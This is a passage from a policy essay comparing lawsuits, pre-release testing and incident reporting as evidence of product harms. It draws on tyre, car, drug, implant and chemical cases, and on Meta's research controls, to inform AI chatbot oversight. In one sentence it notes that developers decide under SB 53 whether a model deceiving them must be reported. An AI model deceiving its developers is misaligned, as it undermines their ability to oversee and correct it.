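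In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which required manufacturers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems to report crashes if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. They had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Regulators no longer had to wait for a quarterly report, as they had with the ignition switch, or for a company to decide that its system was at fault.

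Six weeks later NHTSA opened a new Autopilot investigation because of 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The order was too recent to have contributed much to that decision, but its reports helped the agency broaden the inquiry. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

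Fast reporting still depends on the company learning of the crash. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and that airbags go off in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Under a looser version of the order, in effect since June 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes and no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

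*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a lawsuit can uncover evidence a company has not provided. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The lawsuit began in 2021. For years the plaintiffs could not get a key set of crash data from Tesla, which said it could not find the data. Their expert later recovered it from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made mistakes in handling the data but had not deliberately hidden it.

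On August 1, 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and the driver two-thirds. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict came more than six years after the crash and 20 months after the recall, so it could not have been the first warning about Autopilot. But the plaintiffs reconstructed the crash in far more detail than a form filed under the order would provide.

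### The intervals compared

The table applies the same test to all four products. The "usable record" dates are the earliest for which there is good evidence, and the companies might dispute some of them.

| Product | First known harm | Company had a usable record | Regulator had a usable record | Prominent public warning | Recall or withdrawal | First harm to regulator's record | Regulator's record to recall |
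|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres | 1992 | By 1997 | July 1998 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 6 years | 2 years |
| GM ignition switch | 2005 | 2007 | June 2007 | February 2014 | February 2014 | 2 years | Nearly 7 years |
| Vioxx | Unknown; on sale from May 1999 | March 2000 | 2000 | 2000 | September 2004 | About 1 year from first sale | Over 4 years |
| Tesla Autopilot | May 2016 | May 2016 | By June 2016 | June 2016 | December 2023 | Under 2 months | Over 7 years |

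Firestone was the only product for which most of the delay came before the regulator had a usable record. For the other three, NHTSA or the FDA had the record fairly early and then spent years deciding whether the product was to blame. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in those three cases. Cutting a 15-day deadline to three days, for example, saves 12 days, while NHTSA had the trooper's report for more than six years.

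The regulators were sometimes right to wait. A tyre can fail because its owner didn't inflate it properly, and a driver can misuse Autopilot. If NHTSA had ordered a recall after every fatal crash, it would have raised many false alarms. Better evidence about cause shortened the wait in the GM and Vioxx cases. For GM, it came from a plaintiffs' expert who compared two switches, and for Vioxx, from a trial with a placebo group.

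### Evidence from 462 withdrawn medicines

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched the world's medical literature and regulators' records for drugs that companies or authorities had withdrawn since 1950 because of side effects. For 72 percent of the drugs, the evidence for withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Vioxx was therefore unusual in being withdrawn because of a large randomized trial.

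The median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years. In a quarter of cases it was a year or less, and in another quarter it was 15 years or more. The delay did not consistently shorten over the decades, although drug regulation became much stricter after thalidomide.

Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. It is rare enough without a drug that a few good case reports can be convincing. Incident reports are therefore likely to be fastest for injuries that are rare without the product, and controlled trials for those that are common anyway. The researchers did not compare case reports with lawsuits, so their figures cannot show whether lawsuits would have been quicker. They also studied only withdrawn drugs, which leaves out dangerous drugs still on sale, so the true delays could be longer.

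### How far four cases can be trusted

The four histories come from a biased sample too. People investigated and wrote about Firestone and GM because the warnings failed for so long. Bailey testified that manufacturers carried out about 200 recalls a year without NHTSA's influence, and that more than half of the 80 to 100 investigations the agency opened each year ended in a recall. A warranty claim or factory test may have revealed some of those defects within weeks, without attracting attention. Including them would probably make companies' own testing and reporting look much faster. The sample also leaves out defects that nobody has found, as any sample would.

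The dates also can't isolate the effect of each channel. Merck may have withdrawn Vioxx promptly after APPROVe partly because it feared lawsuits. NHTSA's investigation of Firestone depended on journalists, and it gained momentum when plaintiffs' lawyers finally shared their cases. To measure what lawsuits contributed, a researcher would need to compare how long defects in similar products took to surface in places where injured people could sue and in places where they could not.

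The Yamaha Rhino, an off-road vehicle that tipped over too easily, shows how the channels can depend on one another. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates such vehicles, began receiving reports of deaths and injuries in 2005 but saw no clear pattern. In 2007 a Rhino overturned in Ohio and killed ten-year-old Ellie Sand. Her father, John Sand, a house painter, went to a law library, found more than a dozen lawsuits about similar accidents and sent the details to the commission. Yamaha recalled more than 100,000 Rhinos in March 2009, and an official thanked Sand for his information in a voicemail that Reuters reviewed.

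Yamaha itself should have reported the Rhino to the CPSC. Companies must report a product once plaintiffs have won or settled three injury lawsuits over it within two years, or as soon as they learn that it is defective. Yamaha faced about 250 Rhino lawsuits between 2004 and late 2008, and a former CPSC adviser who testified for the plaintiffs concluded that the company had enough information to report by the end of 2005. Claybrook wanted a similar rule for cars, triggered when plaintiffs file three lawsuits over the same defect. If that rule had existed and the companies had obeyed it, NHTSA could have heard about the Firestone tyres by 1993.

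## Which gives the more accurate picture

Claybrook wanted carmakers to report any defect that had drawn three lawsuits. Her rule depends on lawsuits usually pointing to real defects, as they did with Firestone's tyres. But thousands of Americans have also sued over illnesses that the product they blamed probably did not cause. Some of those suits drove a safe drug off the market or helped to bankrupt a company.

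### Silicone breast implants

Companies began selling silicone breast implants in the United States in 1962, 14 years before the FDA gained the power to regulate medical devices. In late 1991 an FDA advisory panel decided the makers had not produced enough data to show the implants were safe, and in January 1992 the agency called for a moratorium on their use. Many women with implants had developed arthritis, lupus, fatigue or other illnesses, and suspected that silicone had turned their immune systems against their bodies.

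Almost 9,000 people sued the manufacturer Dow Corning in 1993, and by May 1995 it faced more than 20,000 individual suits, according to LibreTexts' *Bankruptcy of Dow Corning*. In March 1994, Dow Corning and two other companies signed a $3.75 billion settlement, the largest in the history of US product liability according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits*. But the number of claimants rose above 400,000, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy protection. According to CNNfn's *Dow Corning reaches deal* (1998), the company reached a $3.2 billion deal in July 1998 covering the roughly 170,000 women who had filed claims in the bankruptcy.

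The scientific reviews came after the payouts. In December 1998 a court-appointed panel of scientists reported no proven link between silicone breast implants and disease. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), a review requested by Congress, examined 17 studies of connective tissue diseases, including lupus and scleroderma. The studies consistently found no higher risk among women with implants.

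Individual cases could mislead doctors and juries because so many women had implants, between 1.5 and 1.8 million according to the Institute of Medicine. If 1 percent of women develop one of these diseases for other reasons, at least 15,000 women with implants would have had one anyway. Lawyers who advertised for clients could have found thousands of them even if the implants were harmless, and each woman would have told the truth about her illness.

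The reviews did not fully settle the matter. Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that implant makers or plastic surgeons had funded almost all of the 17 studies. A later study, described in the review *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders*, compared 24,652 women with silicone implants and 98,604 without. Those with implants were about 45 percent more likely to have been diagnosed with an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder, but they may also have seen doctors more often, which would have led to more diagnoses. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024), in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*, still call the link contentious. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

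The Institute of Medicine thought the main dangers were instead ruptures, infections, pain and scar tissue that tightened around the implant. It also found that manufacturers had changed their designs many times with little or no testing beforehand. Better testing could have measured some of these local problems and would have given the courts more evidence when women began to sue.

### Bendectin and the silica diagnoses

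Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide to Americans, also made Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. Tens of millions of pregnant women took it from the 1950s onwards. About 3 percent of all babies have a serious birth defect, so some 30,000 of every million babies exposed to Bendectin would have had one even if the drug was harmless. Parents began suing in the 1970s. Merrell won most of the cases that went to trial, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of litigation and insurance.

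Large studies did not find that Bendectin caused birth defects. The FDA had not ordered the drug's withdrawal, and in 2013 it approved a pill with the same two active ingredients. By then, American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness. Their nausea in those years was also a harm, but they had no obvious defendant to sue.

The Bendectin plaintiffs blamed real injuries on the wrong cause. In a mass of lawsuits over silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing fine silica dust, many of the diagnoses themselves were unreliable. Janis Graham Jack, a federal judge in Texas, ordered about 10,000 plaintiffs to each name the doctor who had diagnosed them. More than 9,000 replied, and almost all their diagnoses came from the same 12 doctors. Law firms had worked with screening companies that X-rayed potential clients in bulk. When lawyers questioned one of the doctors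 under oath, he withdrew about 3,600 diagnoses. Thousands of the plaintiffs had also claimed to have asbestosis, although doctors rarely see both diseases in one person.

In her 2005 ruling, *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, Jack concluded that the diagnoses were "manufactured for money". Discovery, which can expose a company's misconduct, had exposed the flaws in the plaintiffs' evidence. It worked partly because one judge had all the claims in front of her. A judge with a single case would have seen an X-ray and a doctor's signature, and would have had no reason to suspect that the doctor had signed thousands of others. If the defendants had settled early, the claims could have gone on record as 10,000 injured workers.

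### How *Daubert* screens experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families argued that the drug Bendectin had caused their sons' limb defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical similarity to other substances, and a new analysis of published data. Merrell's expert pointed to more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before letting a jury hear the testimony. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and how widely the field accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other experts, in a case about a tyre blowout.

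The Bendectin case went back to a federal appeals court, which ruled in 1995 that the families needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The reason for this threshold is arithmetic. Suppose a drug multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*. For every person who would have fallen ill anyway, *R* people now fall ill, and the drug is responsible for *R* − 1 of them. The chance that it caused a particular patient's illness is therefore

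*(R − 1)/R*

A plaintiff in a civil case must show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury, which requires *R* to be greater than 2.

This test would have excluded the Bendectin claims, but it would also exclude some real harms. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, *R* was about 1.8, so the chance that the drug caused any one patient's heart attack or stroke was about 44 percent. If a court considered nothing else, all 46 Vioxx patients who had a heart attack or stroke would lose, although the drug probably caused about 20 of these events. If implants raise the risk of autoimmune disease by 45 percent, the chance that they caused a given case is 31 percent. Not every court insists on a doubled risk, and a plaintiff can strengthen her case by ruling out other causes, for example by showing that she was young and did not smoke.

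*Daubert* also makes it harder for plaintiffs to win when nobody has studied the product, because the judge may exclude their experts for having too little evidence. The rule can therefore protect companies that avoided doing studies, as well as the makers of well-studied products like Bendectin.

A regulator can act on weaker evidence than a court can. In 1994 the FDA moved to end the use of Parlodel for stopping milk production after childbirth, because of reports of strokes and seizures. Several federal courts, including the appeals court in *Glastetter v. Novartis* (2001), later excluded experts who blamed the drug for strokes. Both decisions could be reasonable, because the FDA was weighing a possible danger against a small benefit, while the court had to decide whether the drug had caused one woman's stroke. A ruling like this does not establish that the drug was safe.

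### The C8 settlement

The best argument for the accuracy of litigation is the case of DuPont, where a lawsuit showed that the company had not met its legal duty to report risks. DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and some of the chemical got into the local drinking water. A lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying. He obtained internal documents through discovery and sent many of them to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. The agency later accused DuPont of having withheld information about C8 since the 1980s, although federal law required companies to report substantial risks. DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to resolve the accusations.

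Residents then brought a class action over the water. Under a settlement reached in 2004, DuPont paid $70 million, much of which the residents' side spent on a health survey. About 69,000 people answered questions about their health and gave blood, typically for $400 each. The two sides chose three epidemiologists to study whether C8 caused disease, and DuPont paid for their research. The two sides agreed in advance that if the panel found a "probable link" to a disease, DuPont would not dispute that C8 could cause it, and residents who had it could sue. If the panel found no such link, residents would give up their claims for that disease.

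By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six of the more than 50 conditions it considered: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. About 3,500 people with these six conditions sued, and in 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million.

The C8 survey avoided the selection problem in the implant cases because the payment attracted healthy people as well as sick ones. Blood tests also let the researchers compare people with more and less C8 in their bodies. Both sides had accepted the panel's authority before either knew whom the results would help, whereas the implant makers agreed to pay billions before the court's scientists had reported.

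Some of the six links could be coincidences. If researchers test 50 conditions at the usual 5 percent level, they should expect two or three to look significant even if the chemical does nothing. The panel guarded against this by also weighing other studies, and in 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified C8 as a cause of cancer in humans. The delay is a bigger drawback, because DuPont had been using the chemical since 1951. The study also depended on an unusual settlement that no court could have imposed. A chatbot company could agree to something similar, with users' conversation logs in place of blood tests, if enough users consented.

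### Injuries that never lead to a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study used hospital records in New York State to count the harms that courts miss. Its researchers reviewed the records of a random sample of patients from 1984, judged which patients had been injured through negligence, and then checked the state's records of malpractice claims.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) report that reviewers identified 280 patients with negligent injuries, of whom eight had filed claims. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed is about 1.5 percent, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2 percent. Most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries the reviewers did not attribute to negligence. An official who used malpractice claims to look for careless treatment would therefore have missed about 98 percent of it and spent most of the time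 on other cases.

The study also shows how the two kinds of error can hide each other. New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. Only about one negligently injured patient in 65 sued, not the one in eight that a reader might infer from those totals, because most of the claims came from other patients. Shavell proposed raising damages in proportion to make up for injurers who escape suit, and here a court would have had to multiply them by 65 or more.

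The reviewers could have misjudged some cases, and courts do reject many weak claims. Malpractice is also an imperfect guide to AI. Patients know they have been in hospital, but someone rejected for a job by an algorithm may not know that one was involved. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *What Comes After Harm?* that only 6 percent of 1,060 AI incident records mentioned compensation. The true share may be higher because of private settlements, but the database also leaves out harms that no journalist noticed.

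### Reports that doctors don't file

Incident reports miss most harms too. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent. Most of these systems relied on doctors volunteering reports, and a company with a legal duty to report should do better. But the company has to hear about an injury first, and it often depends on the same doctors for that information.

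Officials could correct for under-reporting if its rate were constant. If they knew that 94 percent of reactions always went unreported, they could multiply the number of reports by 17. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 percent, which implies multiplying by anything from about 6 to 50. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital records. The number of reports ranged from zero to 130 percent of hospital cases, depending on the reaction. Ranking the 20 reactions by number of reports would therefore partly reflect how readily doctors reported each one.

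Publicity can change the reporting rate within months. The FDA received 729 compulsory reports about silicone implants in 1990, 20,160 in 1992 and 32,884 in 1994, according to *Silicone Gel Breast Implant Adverse Event Reports* (Brown, Parmentier and colleagues, 1998). Reports rose 45-fold in four years without a matching rise in the danger of the implants. Their content also changed. In 1988, ruptures and leaks made up 87 percent of the common problems that manufacturers reported. By 1992, most reports described a "reaction", a catch-all term, and 15 percent of a sample of those gave no symptom or diagnosis. Of 70 reports of women's deaths, 53 did not mention a cause.

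Brown and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, write that plastic surgeons, consumers and lawyers inundated manufacturers with complaints, and that the manufacturers seem to have passed on too many rather than too few. A lawsuit can generate an incident report, because a company that learns of an alleged injury from the suit has to tell the regulator. An official who sees 20,000 lawsuits and 20,000 reports may think the reports independently confirm the lawsuits, when both describe the same women.

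Some plaintiffs' firms look for clients on a large scale. In an account published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), two lawyers, one of whom leads a product-liability practice, describe mass litigation as beginning with investors' research and targeted advertising. They write from the defendants' side, and advertising can also reach injured people who would otherwise never learn what hurt them. Even so, a sudden rise in claims may show only that a campaign has started.

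The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. From 1995, the FDA let breast implant makers report counts of common problems in quarterly summaries, which it kept out of its main database. This explains at least part of the drop in reports that year. The Associated Press's *Breast Implant Injuries Hidden As Patients’ Questions Mount* quotes a patient who had believed that implants were becoming safer.

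### When a small number of reports is enough

The FDA's later records on implants contain a strong signal and a weak one. The strong one concerns a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In 2011 the agency identified a possible link to breast implants, and by June 2024 it had received reports of 1,380 cases and 64 deaths, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*. At least 73 percent of the cases involved implants with a textured surface. Like severe liver injury, the disease is so rare without the product that even a modest number of reports is persuasive evidence of a link, and laboratories can confirm the diagnosis. A trial before sale would almost certainly have missed the lymphoma because it is rare and the median time from the last implant to diagnosis was eight years.

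The weak signal comes from many more reports. The FDA received 9,458 reports of fatigue, joint pain, memory trouble and similar symptoms between 2008 and June 2023, according to its *Medical Device Reports for Systemic Symptoms in Women with Breast Implants*. It says the cause remains unclear. These symptoms are common in women without implants, and publicity affects how many are reported. Crotti (2020), in *FDA: Thousands of new breast-implant-related illnesses reported*, notes that the FDA received 2,497 reports of "breast implant illness" in a single year, after only 1,080 in almost eleven years. The FDA attributed the rise to the press, social media and a public meeting it had held.

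Even the lymphoma reports can't show which manufacturer's implants are most dangerous. Allergan made the implants in 86 percent of the cases, but that could be because its implants were riskier or because it sold more textured ones.

### Why counts cannot rank two chatbots

Suppose two companies must report every hospital admission they hear about in which a user had followed their chatbot's medical advice. The table, which uses invented figures, starts with the number of reports and corrects it one step at a time.

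| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 300 | 60 | A |
| Reports per million users, with 60 million users for A and 4 million for B | 5 | 15 | B |
| Admissions per million users, if A's company hears of 10 percent of them and B's company of 60 percent | 50 | 25 | A |
| Admissions per million users beyond those expected among similar people without a chatbot (45 for A and 5 for B) | 5 | 20 | B |

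Each correction changes the answer, so an official who stopped at the third row would punish the company with the safer product. Chatbot A might have many expected admissions because sick people prefer it, and B might have a high reporting rate because its company monitors conversations more carefully.

The companies could easily supply the number of users, and OpenAI has published its own. Estimating how many admissions a company doesn't hear about requires a second source, such as hospital records. The last row needs a comparison group, which neither lawsuits nor incident reports provide.

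### AI in federal court opinions

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) looks at which AI disputes reach federal judges. Yu and Hutson searched the US government's online repository for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727 and removed those in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. They developed categories by reading batches of cases, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest and checked a sample by hand.

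The largest group, 217 opinions (39 percent), concerned AI as a tool in litigation, such as when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. Another 135 (24 percent) were about intellectual property and 86 (15 percent) about consumer protection, which included misleading investors. Data protection accounted for 43, discrimination for 22 and competition for 18. Only 38 opinions (7 percent) fell under "harmful conduct", the category closest to the Raines' claims, and some of those were purely financial disputes.

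Yu and Hutson compared these categories with those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The 261 incidents involving failures and limitations of AI systems, 26 percent of the database, had no clear counterpart among the opinions, and neither did the 84 incidents of disinformation and surveillance. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of incidents but 4 percent of opinions, or 6 percent without the cases about AI as a litigation tool, which seems the fairer comparison. Intellectual property showed the opposite pattern, with 135 opinions and only two incidents in the nearest category, so someone relying on the database would learn little about the disputes between authors and AI companies.

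The researchers conclude that which harms appear in federal opinions depends more on existing law than on where the harms occur. An artist can sue under copyright law, but a voter who has read a fake news story usually has no claim. Even a case that reaches a judge may leave the facts unsettled. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks blamed the company's recommendation algorithm. The court dismissed their claims because a federal law protects websites from liability for what users post, and it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

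Yu and Hutson compared two sets of proportions and did not trace individual incidents to court, so they can't say what share of AI harms leads to a lawsuit. One person matched the incident categories to the legal ones, and someone else might have matched them differently. The search missed opinions that used words such as "algorithm" instead of "AI". It also left out state courts, where the Raines sued, and any case that ended without a written opinion, as many settlements do. A study of state-court complaints could find many more physical injuries.

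### AI incidents and company filings

US companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about important risks. Their filings are separate from incident reports and show what companies tell the public when the law makes them decide which risks matter. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could examine what a company involved had disclosed before and after.

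In half of those cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2 percent. But the share of incidents whose type of risk companies did not mention fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

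Even these figures probably overstate how much the companies disclosed, because the study counted general warnings as coverage. A filing that said AI might produce inaccurate answers could match hundreds of incidents it did not describe. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not filing with the securities regulator, and its incidents come largely from news reports. The companies did not necessarily break the law by disclosing little, since they need not mention a harm that costs investors nothing. But a similar bias could affect incident reporting wherever a company judges whether an event is serious enough to report, as SB 53 lets developers do when a model deceives them.

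### Scoring the channels

The scores below are for each channel as it usually works. An incident-reporting law that companies ignored, as DuPont allegedly did, would score lower, and so would a lawsuit that settled before discovery.

| Channel | Does the harm exist? | Did the product cause it? | How often does it happen? | What did the company know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Fair. They find severe injuries with an identifiable victim, but miss most others and can raise false alarms. | Fair. Experts can explain a single failure well, but common diseases require large studies. | Poor. Few injured people sue, and advertising changes how many do. | Good, if the case reaches discovery. |
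| Testing before release | Good for harms that testers look for, poor for the rest. | Good, if the test has a comparison group and enough people. | Good under test conditions, uncertain outside them. | Fair. The results show what the company found, but not what it later learned from users. |
| Incident reports | Good for distinctive injuries, poor for common ones. | Poor, unless the injury is rare without the product. | Poor without the number of users and the share of incidents reported. | Fair. A report proves that the company knew by that date, but it may have known earlier. |

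Legislators could raise some of these scores with small changes. If SB 53's reporting form included a field for the number of people who had used the model, officials could at least calculate the second row of the chatbot table. Courts could appoint neutral scientists before a mass settlement instead of after it, though neither change would show how many injuries go unnoticed.

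## What companies look for, record and keep secret

Companies sometimes know how often their products do harm, which lawsuits and incident reports can rarely establish. Jason Sattizahn was a safety researcher at Meta, which owns Facebook, from 2018 to 2024. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, told a Senate subcommittee that 9 percent of people who used Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods, had reported a bad experience in the past month. That is about 90 million people. The public has this figure because he chose to reveal it after leaving the company. Survey answers can be unreliable, but these give the share of users who reported a bad experience, not just the number.

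A fact about an AI harm normally becomes public only if the company looks for it, records it and discloses it to somebody outside, and the recipient is free to publish it. Lawsuits and regulation can make each of these steps more or less likely, and not always in the way their supporters intend.

### Looking: the advantages of not knowing

Shavell thought strict liability could give companies enough reason to study their risks. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that this assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research. They usually can't when a chemical causes cancer decades later, because a plaintiff must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause the disease, and often only the manufacturer has both the information and the money to do the study.

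Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the danger, and a $20 million redesign would remove it. Testing costs the company $3 million on average, which is the price of the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying for the redesign. If the company has to pay for all the harm, skipping the test costs it $10 million on average, so it tests. But if victims could prove their case for only a tenth of the harm without the company's own study, skipping the test costs the company only $1 million on average. The company then saves $2 million on average by not testing, even though this leaves society $7 million worse off.

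Wagner calls the two halves of this problem "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge". Only some courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing matched the best science of its day. A manufacturer whose tests fall slightly short may lose that protection and have its own results used against it. She reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. That fits her argument, although companies might have skipped many of those tests just to save money.

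In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product. The usual argument is that a company that did no testing has broken this legal duty, so its ignorance shouldn't help it. But Wagner thinks the duty is circular in practice, because the plaintiff still has to prove that the product caused the illness, and the missing test is the evidence that would have proved it.

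Wagner proposes shifting the burden of proof. A plaintiff would have to show that the manufacturer skipped minimal testing, that she was exposed to the product in normal use, and that it could plausibly have caused her serious illness. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner still argues that liability rules must make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

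The 1997 argument covers only harms that take a long time to appear. Wagner accepts that plaintiffs can more easily trace an immediate injury, or a disease so rare that it points to one product. Harms from chatbots fall between these cases. A conversation leaves a record that a family can find, as the Raines did, so a developer can't rely on ignorance to defeat every claim. But to show that long conversations make suicide more likely, plaintiffs would have to compare many users, and the developer has most of the data.

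Regulation that requires tests has a better record of making companies look for harms. Wagner cites a National Research Council study that found enough data for at least a partial health assessment of 92 percent of drugs and 94 percent of pesticides, which regulators require companies to test. The figure was about 10 percent for largely unregulated chemicals.

A rule that only requires companies to report what they already know can discourage them from looking for harms, as liability can. The main US chemicals law required companies to file a notice before making a new chemical and include any safety data they already had. Only about 17 percent of these notices contained anything on long-term effects. A company that reported a hazard could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales, while a company with nothing to report would probably escape attention. Wagner (2004) makes the same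 criticism of environmental regulation more generally. The criticism also applies to SB 53's incident reports, since a developer that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents to report.

### Meta's research on children

In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had recently left Meta, told Congress that the company's products worsened teenagers' mental health. Sattizahn testified that Meta responded by tightening control over research. He said that in sensitive areas such as child safety, researchers needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage, and the company restricted their topics, questions and methods. He also said Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

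Sattizahn moved to Meta's virtual reality (VR) division in 2022. In one of his first studies there, 44 percent of users said they had experienced harm, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances, in the past three weeks. Women were about twice as likely as men to say the harm had caused them anxiety or stress. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have. He also said that when a study in Germany found that children using VR had received demands for sex acts and nude photos, the company told him to erase the evidence.

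A second witness supported part of this account. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) describes leading research on youth safety in VR and concluding that Meta had no interest in prioritizing users' safety. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Savage was told not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to Fox News. The company said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being. In written answers to senators, Cayce Savage rejected Meta's suggestion that the allegations were a "false narrative" (Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*).

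The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, because the main allegation is that lawyers controlled which questions the studies covered. Two former employees, however, can't show how Meta treated all its research. Haugen's disclosures showed the public what Meta had found, but if Sattizahn is right about the timing, they also gave Meta a reason to find out less.

### Recording: lawyers and lost files

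Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. The idea is that clients who can speak freely will let their lawyers talk them out of breaking the law. The privilege covers what the client and lawyer said to each other but not the underlying facts, so a carmaker can't hide its crash figures by e-mailing them to a lawyer. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit.

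A company can bring part of a safety review under legal privilege by having a lawyer commission it. Suppose an engineer writes to a product manager that a chatbot gives worse advice in long conversations. A user who sues the company can normally obtain that message. If the engineer had instead written it in reply to a lawyer assessing the company's legal risk, the company would claim that it was privileged. The user could still ask for the test results, but would have to know that they existed and work out what they meant without the engineer's explanation.

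Courts sometimes reject a company's claim that a report is legally protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over alleged violations of the District's consumer-protection law. Meta later asked for the return of four documents it had handed over, claiming privilege. In two, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled in October 2025 that Meta had to produce all four (*Order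 Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

The judge relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

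Two California courts looked at the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, covered the federal ruling. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, discuss both rulings in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta. The federal court had employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

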